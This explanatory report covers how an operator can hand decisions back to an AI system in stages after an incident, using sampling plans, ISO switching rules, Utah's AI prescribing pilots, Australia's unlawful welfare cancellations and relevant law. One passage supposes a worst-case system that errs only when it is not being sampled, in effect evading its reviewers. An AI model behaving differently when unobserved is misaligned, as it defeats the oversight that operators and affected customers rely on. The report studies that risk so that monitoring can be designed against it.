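A system that passes the 149-case test has decided foreign-language claims accurately while people still made the decisions that took effect. The insurer doesn't yet know whether customers will understand the system's letters, whether payments will go out correctly, or whether the low error rate will last. It can find out by returning the work to the system in reversible stages.

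### The four stages

| Stage | What it can reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Error rate on real claims; files the system can't process | The system passes the test against the restoration bar |
| The system proposes, a person confirms | Faults in letters, payments and the reviewers' software | Two weeks without such a fault; blind checks still meet the bar |
| Automation of a random tenth of claims | Appeals, complaints and other reactions | At most one error in a month's 200 automated claims |
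| Full automation with sampled checks | Later deterioration | None; the checks continue |

Shadow running can't show how people react to a decision. For example, a refused customer may send in a second letter, and the system then has to process a kind of file that did not come up during the shadow run.

The evidence also has to come from the category of decisions being returned. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a comparison with clinicians on 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. That figure is weak evidence about renewals, because deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding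 whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. The top diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases, but experts preferred the AI's answer in 36.1% of the mismatches they reviewed, so disagreement with a clinician isn't always an error by the system.

When a person confirms each of the system's proposals, automation bias makes the agreement rate a poor measure of accuracy. The insurer should therefore have reviewers keep deciding a random sample of cases without seeing the proposals, and use this stage mainly to find practical faults.

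In the next stage, the system decides 200 claims a month by itself, and reviewers recheck all of them within a day or two. A system with a 0.5% error rate meets the condition in the table 74% of the time, and one with a 2% rate only 9%. The insurer could also let the system issue approvals first and leave refusals to people. This protects customers from the original fault but provides no evidence about automated refusals.

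### How Utah's medical pilots use stages

Utah's pilots follow similar stages, though they are first deployments rather than returns after an incident. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) is about Nolla Health's app, which began prescribing acne creams and gels in October 2026.

| Pilot | A physician checks before release | A physician checks afterwards | Later checks |
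|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | A sample |
| Nolla, acne treatment | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10%, monthly |

Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes Doctronic's second stage, but Fortune (2026) gives a different version of the plan, in which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each medication category and then 10% of later ones. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs. If 250 is the total for all categories, physicians will check an average of little more than one renewal per drug before the first stage ends, and could easily miss a fault that affects only one drug.

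Even if the system makes no errors in 250 patients, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%, or 3% if only 100 patients are checked. Nolla's smaller number is easier to defend because its creams and gels carry less risk. Its monthly checks may not find a wrong prescription until weeks after the patient has started using it, a delay that would be unacceptable for many other drugs.

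About three months after launch, Doctronic's system was still in its first stage. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and at most a minor-to-moderate risk in cases where the system and its supervising clinicians disagreed.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the five-month results. The system proposed a renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who found 31% of these referrals overcautious.

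The system has a 9% error rate if every disagreement over a renewal counts as an error, and would fail the insurer's test badly, but the rate may be close to zero if only harmful renewals count. The physicians also judged the proposals using information the AI had gathered, so their 91% agreement rate is probably higher than it would have been if they had examined the patients independently.

In Utah's pilots, August AI, which handles refills, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor therapy, must also get written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, HealthDay reports. Requiring approval is safer than reducing oversight automatically after a fixed number of patients, provided the regulator looks at the results. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that August AI's later phases rely on retroactive review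 alone.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The stages so far move in one direction. In 1943, the statistician Harold Dodge published a rule for factory production lines that also moves back. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews this rule, known as CSP-1, and its many successors. In the insurer's terms, it works like this:

1. Reviewers check every claim until i claims in a row are correct.
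2. They then check only a random fraction f of the claims.
3. As soon as they find an error, they go back to checking every claim.

The average lengths of the two phases determine the long-run share of claims that people review. Let p be the system's error rate and q = 1 − p its rate of correct decisions.

During full review, each attempt at a clean run ends at the first error or after i correct claims. An attempt lasts (1 − qⁱ) / p claims on average and succeeds with probability qⁱ, so reviewers need 1 / qⁱ attempts on average. Full review therefore lasts

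u = (1 − qⁱ) / (p × qⁱ) claims

During sampling, a claim sends the system back only if it is wrong and reviewers happen to check it, which has probability f × p. Sampling therefore lasts

v = 1 / (f × p) claims

and reviewers check f × v = 1 / p of them. Dividing the claims they check by all claims gives

share reviewed = (u + f × v) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The table uses i = 149 and f = 10%, with the insurer's 2,000 claims spread evenly over a 30-day month. Reviewers correct every error they find.

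| True error rate | Average length of full review | Average length of sampling | Share reviewed | Uncorrected errors, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 days | 30 days | 19% | 0.41% |
| 1% | 5 days | 15 days | 33% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 14 days | 7.5 days | 69% | 0.61% |
| 5% | 21 months | 3 days | Over 99% | 0.02% |

The plan adjusts the amount of review to the quality of the system without requiring anyone to know the error rate. The share of decisions left with uncorrected errors peaks at about 0.73%, when the true error rate is 1.4%. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. Above that error rate, fewer errors go uncorrected because the system spends more time under full review.

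If the error rate jumps from 0.5% to 5% during sampling, reviewers find an error after an average of 200 claims, or three days. But the jump has about a 10% chance of going unnoticed for a week. To reduce that chance to 5%, the insurer would have to check 13% of the claims.

The drawback is that a healthy system also goes back to full review, on average after about a month of sampling. At a 0.5% error rate, review averages only 63 hours a month, but reviewers check about seven claims a day for weeks and then suddenly have to check 67. An insurer that has moved its reviewers to other work can handle this increase only if it can call people back at short notice.

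At f = 10%, about nine errors go uncorrected before reviewers find one, whatever the error rate. The insurer should therefore check past claims as well as future ones. *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that an organisation doing administrative work may inspect every record from the same period if it finds too many faulty ones. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, includes a plan called CSP-5, in which inspectors who find a faulty item also check the rest of the group it was drawn from. For the insurer, that would mean reviewing nine more claims, which would take 90 minutes. The insurer would probably learn more from reviewing recent claims with the same type of letter.

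### A clean run is not a new certificate

The number 149 comes from the restoration test, but it provides much weaker protection in Dodge's plan. A system with a 2% error rate has a 5% chance of passing that test on a single attempt. In Dodge's plan, the system can start a new run after every error, and it gets through full review after about two weeks on average. The plan limits the average number of uncorrected errors, but it will eventually return almost any system to sampling.

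A later plan by Belyaev fixes this with a counter that starts at 149. Each claim that reviewers check lowers it by one, and each error adds 149. Sampling begins when the counter reaches zero. According to Hryniewicz, a system eventually gets stuck in full review if its error rate is at least 1/i, or 0.67% for the insurer. Under Belyaev's plan, a system with a 2% error rate has only about a 6% chance of ever returning to sampling. One at 0.5% always returns, but takes about nine days on average instead of three.

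The insurer should also find out why an error occurred before it restarts the count. If the system has misread a foreign letter in the same way as before, a run of easier letters without errors doesn't show that the fault is fixed.

### Plans that tolerate isolated errors

In 1951, Dodge and Torrey changed the rule for ending the sampling phase. Under their plan, CSP-2, reviewers keep sampling after one error and return to full review only if they find another among the next k claims they check. Usually k equals i, but the insurer can choose a smaller k.

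| Plan, with i = 149 and f = 10% | Sampling phase at 0.5% errors | Sampling phase at 5% errors | Uncorrected errors before return, at 5% | Highest long-run rate of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-1 | 1 month | 3 days | 9 | 0.73% |
| CSP-2, k = 149 | 2.9 months | 6 days | 18 | 0.98% |
| CSP-2, k = 50 | 5.5 months | 6 days | 19 | 1.07% |

CSP-2 with k = 50 seems better for the insurer. It interrupts a healthy system about twice a year instead of once a month, but leaves about ten more errors uncorrected when the error rate jumps to 5%. CSP-1 still makes sense where a single error can do serious harm.

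Dodge and Torrey also proposed CSP-3, in which reviewers check the next four claims after an error and return to full review if any is wrong. If the old fault has fully returned, with a 20% error rate, reviewers will find another error in those four claims 59% of the time. A healthy system fails this check only 2% of the time.

A multi-level plan reduces the checks gradually. In Lieberman and Solomon's 1955 version, a clean run moves the system from full review to review of a fraction f of decisions, the next clean run moves it to f², and so on. An error moves it back one level. With f = 50%, the insurer would check half of the claims, then a quarter, then an eighth. Starting at 10% would make the next level 1%. If the error rate jumped to 5% at that level, the insurer would take a month to notice and would leave about 99 errors uncorrected. For cases where quality may suddenly collapse,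 Derman, Littauer and Solomon proposed a stricter version in which any error returns the system to full review.

All of these plans react to one or two errors and ignore the longer record. Bourke's 2002 plan keeps a running total based on the gaps between errors, and full review resumes when the total reaches a set limit. For a good error rate of 0.5% and a bad rate of 2%, gaps shorter than about 92 checked claims raise the total and longer gaps lower it. A gap of 20 claims adds 72, and a gap of 200 subtracts 108, though the total never falls below zero. Hryniewicz reports that, among plans with the same quality limit in Bourke's examples, this one went much longer between returns to full review than CSP-1 or CSP-2 when each was at its worst.

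### The switching rules of ISO 2859-1

Factories often inspect batches instead of single items. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the best-known rules for this, ISO 2859-1. An inspector takes a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample has few enough faults. The history of the batches then determines how strict the next inspection is. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the numbers:

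| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch fails |
| Tightened to discontinued | 5 batches fail under tightened inspection |

According to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the standard, the rules are meant to protect the buyer when quality falls and to reward consistently good quality with less inspection. This edition adds a further step in which inspectors skip some randomly chosen batches. Using such rules for claims is reasonable, since ISO (1999) already listed data, records and administrative procedures among their uses.

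The insurer could check 47 of each week's 467 foreign-language claims and pass the week if at most one is wrong. A system with a 0.5% error rate would fail about 2% of weeks, and one with a 5% error rate would fail 69%. At the 5% rate, two failures would take about three weeks on average, and roughly 60 errors would go out uncorrected in that time. This is far slower than Dodge's plan, but a weekly schedule suits a manager who has to plan staff time.

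Tightened inspection could mean that a week passes only if all 47 claims are correct. If five such weeks fail, the insurer should end sampling, send the category back to people and ask the engineers for a new repair. Dodge's plan lacks this last step, so it can alternate between full review and sampling forever. An insurer using that plan could add the step by limiting how many returns to full review it accepts in a year.

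### Where AI systems break the assumptions

Dodge assumed that every item has the same chance of being faulty and that one fault doesn't make another more likely. An AI system's errors often come in clusters, because many letters share the same form or abbreviation. A run of 149 claims also covers only a little more than two days. If a group of foreign clinics sends its claims in the last week of each month, a clean run in the first week doesn't show that the system handles those claims correctly. The insurer can require at least a month of full review, even if the run is complete sooner.

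Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without Dodge's assumption, but a different one. The worst case is a system that makes no errors during full review and only errors during sampling. On average, nine errors would then go uncorrected in every 159 claims, which raises the limit from 0.73% to

(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i) = 9 / 159 = 5.7%

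Later statisticians compared this case to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. The insurer's system shouldn't be able to tell whether a reviewer will check a claim, so the true limit is probably much closer to Dodge's. But a software update on the day sampling begins could have a similar effect.

**Stable inputs.** A system's error rate can change with its inputs, even if the system stays the same. Suppose it gets 0.5% of typed letters and 4% of handwritten ones wrong. If a fifth of letters are handwritten, its overall error rate is 1.2%. If small clinics send more claims after the summer holidays and the handwritten share rises to half, the rate rises to 2.25%, which is above the restoration bar.

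People may also change what they submit once they learn what an automated system approves. In Utah, an outside team that tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. If an insurer's customers changed their submissions in this way, the result would mostly be wrong approvals. Customers don't appeal those, so the insurer's random checks have to include approvals.

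If reviewers miss half of the errors, a jump in the error rate to 5% takes six days to notice, instead of three with perfect reviewers. If they mistake correct decisions for errors, they return sound systems to human review too often. When reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct decisions but catch every real error, a system with a 0.5% error rate appears to have a rate of 1.5%, and the share of claims under review rises from 19% to about 51%. A second reviewer should therefore confirm an apparent error before the whole category returns to human review.

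Missed errors are harder to control at this stage. Someone who checks seven claims a day from a system that is working well will encounter a real error about once a month and may stop looking carefully. Planted errors are therefore more useful now than at the start of the review.

ISO's rules apply to one producer with one production process, and each process needs its own inspection record. By that logic, a new version of the model should start a new record, even if the supplier calls the change small.

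### What should reopen the test

Some changes are good reason to test again before any sample shows an error.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, its instructions or the translation software | Run the new version in shadow and repeat the test before using it |
| A new language or type of document | Send those claims to people until they have passed a test of their own |
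| A seasonal change in the mix of claims | Check more of the growing group for several weeks |
| New policy terms | Write new reference decisions and test the affected claims |
| A misreading of the original kind | Return the category to people and replay the claim |
| Reviewers falling behind with the checks | Automate fewer claims until they catch up |

Model updates are the easiest change to overlook, particularly for an operator that rents its system. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep" in her commentary on the Utah pilot. She argued that once a customer has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at first. The draft agreement with Doctronic limits renewals to a fixed list of drugs and requires the state's written approval for amendments to the company's proposal. An insurer's contract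 should also require notice of every new model version and enough time to test it.

The insurer can look for unannounced changes by running the same 100 settled claims through the live system every morning. If two answers normally differ from one day to the next and 15 differ today, something has probably changed. The check takes no reviewer time unless it triggers an alarm. It can't show whether the new answers are better, and it won't detect changes that affect only claims unlike those 100.

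Some triggers call for only a partial return to human review. If the insurer starts receiving 200 claims a month in a new language, it can send only those claims to human reviewers, who would produce 149 test cases in about three weeks while the system continued to decide the other claims. After Utah's medical licensing board protested that Doctronic's system put residents at risk, the state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

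### When the right answer arrives months late

All of these plans depend on reviewers being able to tell soon after a decision whether it was right. For most of the insurer's claims, they can tell by reading the letter and the policy. For others, they can tell only after later events, such as a court ruling on an appeal or a patient falling ill after stopping a treatment that the insurer refused to cover.

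Dodge's plan works much less well when the insurer is slow to learn whether decisions were correct. If that takes three months, the insurer detects a jump to 5% errors after about 93 days instead of three. By then the system has decided 6,200 claims and made 310 errors. The insurer also can't count a claim as correctly decided just because nobody has complained yet, so 149 recent claims without an appeal aren't a clean run.

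The simplest protection is to expand automation only as fast as results show whether its earlier decisions were right. If the system decides only a tenth of the claims for the first three months, it decides 600 before the first full set of results is available. At a 5% error rate, that means 30 errors, compared with 300 if it had decided every claim. In Utah, Doctronic's pilot leaves most measures of patients' outcomes to its later phases. Each renewal covers up to 90 days of medication, so a physician's immediate agreement with it can't show how the patient is doing three months later.

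Until later outcomes are known, the insurer can provisionally treat the decisions from blind review as correct. Reviewers will sometimes be wrong too, and the insurer can learn how often by comparing their decisions with those outcomes. If appeals overturn many refusals that reviewers had confirmed, the reference decisions from the restoration test may also have been wrong.

The insurer can also estimate the final number of successful appeals from the early ones:

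expected final number = number so far / share that normally arrives by this time

Suppose 30% of successful appeals normally arrive within a month of the decision. If the insurer has seen six for June's claims by the end of July, it should expect about 20 in total. With so few appeals, the final number could plausibly be from 7 to 44. The insurer should compare June's claims with earlier months at the same age, because recent months otherwise look better. The estimate also assumes that customers appeal as quickly as before, which may stop being true if the automated letters explain refusals less clearly.

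## Who decides on the restart, and what the law requires

After a test is passed, somebody still has to look at the result and decide whether to return the category to automation. At the insurer, that could be the manager whose budget pays for the reviewers, a committee outside the claims department or, in some industries, a regulator. An Australian government department made this kind of decision in October 2026, when it restarted parts of a system that suspends and cancels unemployment benefits.

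### How the Australian system went wrong

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. It penalises people on benefits who miss compulsory tasks, such as job applications and appointments. Private employment services providers set these tasks for most people. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits. Its software is largely rule-based. Austaxpolicy reports that a 2025 independent review examined whether the coded rules had a clear basis in law and policy.

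Someone who repeatedly misses tasks enters a "penalty zone", where a third failure can end their benefit. They then lose four weeks of payments and have to reapply. A Services Australia employee first decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the employee recorded a failure without one, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that staff could spare someone who had, for example, missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. DEWR left the software as it was, and staff never considered whether cancellation was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the official who handles complaints about federal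 agencies, found the cancellations unlawful.

There were 985 of them, affecting 964 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 8, 2022 | The amendment takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter notice the problem |
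| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| July 4, 2024 | DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, pauses cancellations under section 42AF(2) without a public announcement |
| September 24, 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations under section 42AM |
| November 27, 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office |
| March to July 2025 | DEWR pauses penalties under further provisions |
| August and December 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes two critical reports |
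| August 4, 2026 | DEWR announces a partial restart |
| October 26, 2026 | Two elements resume |
| Early 2027 | DEWR expects the rest to resume |

DEWR took almost ten months to pause the cancellations after it learned of the problem, including nearly six weeks to formally request advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted in September 2023, but concluded that the draft advice in March 2024 gave DEWR enough reason to act. Cancellations averaged about 37 a month. At that rate, a pause in March 2024 would have prevented more than 100, and a pause in September 2023 about 350.

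The insurer would face the same choice if its lawyers or engineers wanted more time to confirm a fault. In ten months, the system would get 4,000 foreign-language claims wrong.

### Why the quality checks found nothing

DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, and Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in law and policy. But both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was still lawful. A system that follows an outdated rule will pass a test based on that rule, no matter how many cases it includes. If the insurer's reviewers used last year's policy terms, their reference decisions would have the same defect.

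The agencies could have found the mistake while drafting the amendment. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". DEWR replied that it wanted to support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

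### Categories drawn by section of the Act

DEWR used the legal basis of a decision to choose what to pause.

| Section | Decision | Paused | After October 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42AF(2) | Cancellation for persistent failures | July 4, 2024 | Still paused |
| 42AM | Cancellation for not reconnecting with employment services within four weeks | September 24, 2024 | Resumed |
| 42AH | Cancellation and exclusion after someone leaves a job voluntarily or loses it through misconduct | March 5, 2025 | Still paused |
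| 42AF(2) | Reduction for persistent failures | March 6, 2025 | Still paused |
| 42AG | Suspension for refusing suitable work | July 5, 2025 | Resumed |
| 42AG | Cancellation for refusing suitable work | July 5, 2025 | Still paused |

Selecting decisions by section number is convenient because the software can identify which section it is applying before a decision takes effect, and nobody has to judge whether a case qualifies. But faults can also occur under other sections. After the first pause, another 45 people wrongly received automated cancellations, this time under section 42AM.

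DEWR found a different error there in late September 2024. The software counted the four weeks from the day it notified people of their failure, instead of the day it told them to reconnect, which gave them two days less. The figure of 45 covers only the weeks between the two pauses. The Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

Pausing all cancellations in July 2024 would have protected people under both sections. DEWR did eventually pause them all, but it went one provision at a time and took a year. It had good reason to suspect a wider problem from the start. Two earlier errors had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long, and DEWR's fixes for those errors created a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

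A wide pause would also have done claimants very little harm. When DEWR stops cancelling benefits, people keep receiving them and no queue builds up for reviewers, whereas the insurer's customers wait for their money when it stops deciding claims. An operator that pauses only penalties therefore has less reason to worry about making the category too wide, although it gives up whatever the penalties were meant to achieve.

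### The conditions for the restart, and the evidence

The Ombudsman recommended that the Secretary not resume cancellations under section 42AF(2) until satisfied that DEWR had corrected the errors and had processes to keep the decisions lawful. In October 2025, the then Secretary promised not to resume any reductions or cancellations until DEWR could clearly show that the process complied with the law, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*.

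In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, her successor, Simon Duggan, made the October 2026 restart depend on successful system testing and other checks. He also wrote that paused provisions would resume only once he was satisfied with them. These conditions left the decision to the head of the department that had made the mistake.

DEWR lists the changes it made before restarting:

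- The software uses the correct dates to calculate the four weeks, and its notices explain what people have to do and by when.
- A provider must declare that it is satisfied a person refused suitable work before the software suspends the payment.
- Provider staff must complete training before they can use the penalty functions.
- DEWR deleted all recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions, so nobody entered the restarted system with a penalty record from before.

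The last measure is sensible, and other operators could copy it. However, DEWR's account of the restart describes the changes but gives no test results, sample sizes or error rates, so readers have to trust that the changes work.

The right test depends on the kind of decision. Date calculations don't vary from one run to the next, so DEWR could recalculate every past deadline and compare it with the correct one. That would be more convincing than the insurer's random sample of 149 cases, which could easily miss a rare combination of dates. Deciding whether a job offer was suitable takes judgement, so DEWR could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of those decisions without seeing the provider's conclusion, and publish how often they disagreed with it.

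The provisions still on hold won't simply go back to automation. DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that people would consider each person's circumstances, such as the risk of homelessness or family violence, before any reduction or cancellation for missed obligations. It also promised to remove automated decisions where the law requires. The Point (2026) reports that the government set aside $44 million, most of it for human decision-makers. According to Shepparton News, Duggan told a Senate committee that this part would take longer because it needed bigger changes to software, procedures and training.

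Compensation has also been slow. By December 2025, DEWR had recommended immediate payments for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of about $873,000, an average of roughly $1,450 each. The Ombudsman called the process unfair because people had to find old records to prove further losses from an error that wasn't theirs. DEWR planned to send invitations to claim under a broader scheme in batches from October 2026, and says people can also apply without an invitation.

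### The objections to the restart

The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, wanted a much wider pause from the beginning. ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024) called on the government to stop every penalty, including suspensions, until an independent legal and human rights review had finished. It argued that DEWR's plan to review its own business rules was not enough. Suspensions continued, and ACOSS (2025) counted a million in a year. A suspended payment resumes in full if the person reconnects in time, but someone with no savings may still miss a rent payment.

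When DEWR announced the restart, the Australian Greens objected in *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) that people who haven't reconnected after four weeks may be in hospital or have lost their home. The party also distrusts the providers, which it says have a financial incentive to threaten suspension. The Ombudsman's findings partly support this concern, because agencies overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions. Requiring a provider to declare that it is satisfied adds little protection if its judgement is the problem.

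DEWR says in its defence that it contacts people up to four times over about four weeks before cancelling a payment, and that a large majority of those who didn't reconnect reported having a job three months later. Many of them probably lost nothing, but the Greens are worried about the minority who didn't find work. Even if 90% of those who didn't reconnect had found jobs, 100 of every 1,000 cancellations would still affect someone without one. The employment figures also don't show whether the cancellations were lawful. DEWR could learn more by trying to reach a random sample of people before their payments end, including through hospitals and homelessness services.

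### The operator, an independent reviewer or a regulator

| Who authorises the return | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Knows the system and can act quickly | Saves money by restarting |
| An independent reviewer | Didn't build or repair the system | Often can only advise, and the operator may be paying |
| A regulator | Can refuse, whatever the operator wants | Slower, and often depends on the operator's data |

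AI developers also decide for themselves when to restart. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, for several weeks. It resumed most of them and kept some paused. Restarting in parts is better than an all-or-nothing decision because the safest environments can resume while the most dangerous stay paused. But Anthropic itself judged when it was safe to continue, and people outside the company bear part of the risk if it was wrong.

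Independent reviewers can find what an operator has missed. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte concluded in 2025 that it couldn't give assurance about the software's decisions, and that the software's logic didn't match the law. These problems went well beyond the one section DEWR had paused first. Deloitte then had to correct errors in its citations. Its *Statement of Assurance* (2025) maintains that the errors didn't affect the findings, but in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. An operator should therefore ask to see the evidence behind an independent report, as it would with an internal one.

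The Ombudsman had no commercial relationship with DEWR, but could only make recommendations. DEWR accepted them all, and the Secretary still decided when to restart.

A regulator can withhold permission to restart. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft for 20 months and allowed it to return in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software. The agency also inspected newly built aircraft itself before certifying them, instead of delegating the inspections to Boeing. That scrutiny makes sense when one failure can kill hundreds of people, but it would be excessive for most insurance claims, and few regulators have enough staff to examine every repaired category of decisions.

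The insurer could reasonably authorise its own restart if the head of claims proposes it and a risk officer who reports to someone else agrees. Both would sign a record of the selection rule, the test result, every failed attempt and the restoration bar as it stood before the test. Pausing should be much easier than restarting, and a single supervisor should be able to send the category to reviewers that same day.

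### Corrective action and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties on a system's provider, the organisation that develops it or sells it under its own name. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

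Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report within a fixed period, and as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident.

| Incident | Latest report after the provider learns of it |
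|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later, so it can't delay reporting because its investigation is unfinished. Until it has informed the authorities, it also must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who rushes out a repair without keeping the old version could break this rule and make the original failure impossible to replay.

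Neither article requires a provider to get permission to restart. A substantially modified high-risk system does need a new conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, but for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Authorities can later order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as decisions about public benefits, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 is in a different chapter from Article 20, but it also concerns high-risk systems, so in practice it should begin to matter on the same dates.

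Some systems in this field will fall outside these duties. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not cover a European equivalent of the Australian system, even though such a system would decide who receives benefits. For health and life insurance, the list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing but not claims. The insurer's system might therefore not count as high-risk, even though a wrongly refused claim can do as much harm as a wrongly priced policy.

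### US federal agencies and medical devices

For US federal agencies, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must also have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs badly until it meets the requirements again.

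The agency decides for itself when that is. Its chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard, with a written justification, if applying it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum thus requires the agency to stop but provides no outside check on the restart, much like the arrangement in Australia.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more control over medical devices. A manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. But under the FDA's guidance on software changes, a repair that only returns a device to its cleared specification usually doesn't need one. The manufacturer must document the repair. If the repair is meant to reduce a risk to health, the manufacturer must normally report it within ten working days of starting it.

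Manufacturers of AI devices can also agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, assesses their risks, and sets out how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. An advantage over a review after each repair is that the manufacturer commits to a standard before it knows how the repaired system performs. The plan works less well for an unforeseen incident, because it may not include the necessary repair.

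The insurer could use the same idea without a regulator. For example, its risk officer could approve a test and a standard for restoring automation after routine updates to the translation software, and require a new decision for any other change.

### Laws that keep a decision with people

Some decisions cannot legally return to full automation, whatever the test results. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review an insurer's refusal of a claim or advance approval for treatment when the refusal is based on medical necessity. As Knight explains, software can still gather the data, apply rules and recommend a refusal, but the director may not rely solely on that recommendation.

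California has had a similar law, SB 1120, since January 2025. It reserves decisions about medical necessity for doctors and other qualified health professionals, and forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. In Michigan, by contrast, the agency decided to end its automated fraud findings.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a general right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, and sets stricter conditions for decisions that use health data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend, so an insurer can't safely assume that Article 22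 doesn't apply to its system just because a reviewer signs off on each decision.

These laws usually protect people from refusals, so approvals can remain automated. If the insurer refuses a quarter of its foreign-language claims, it makes 500 refusals a month. Even if all of them were about medical necessity, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 83 hours a month, compared with 333 for the whole category. Each review may take longer, because a medical director has to judge the treatment as well as read the letter.

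The case for a permanent rule is strongest where a decision calls for discretion, as in Australia, or where a mistake could keep someone from urgent care. A patient can also question a doctor about the reasons for a refusal. The main argument against such a rule is that it stays in force even if the system becomes more accurate than the human reviewers. Legislators then have to decide whether to keep paying for human review, which they can't judge without regular blind comparisons of the system and the reviewers.
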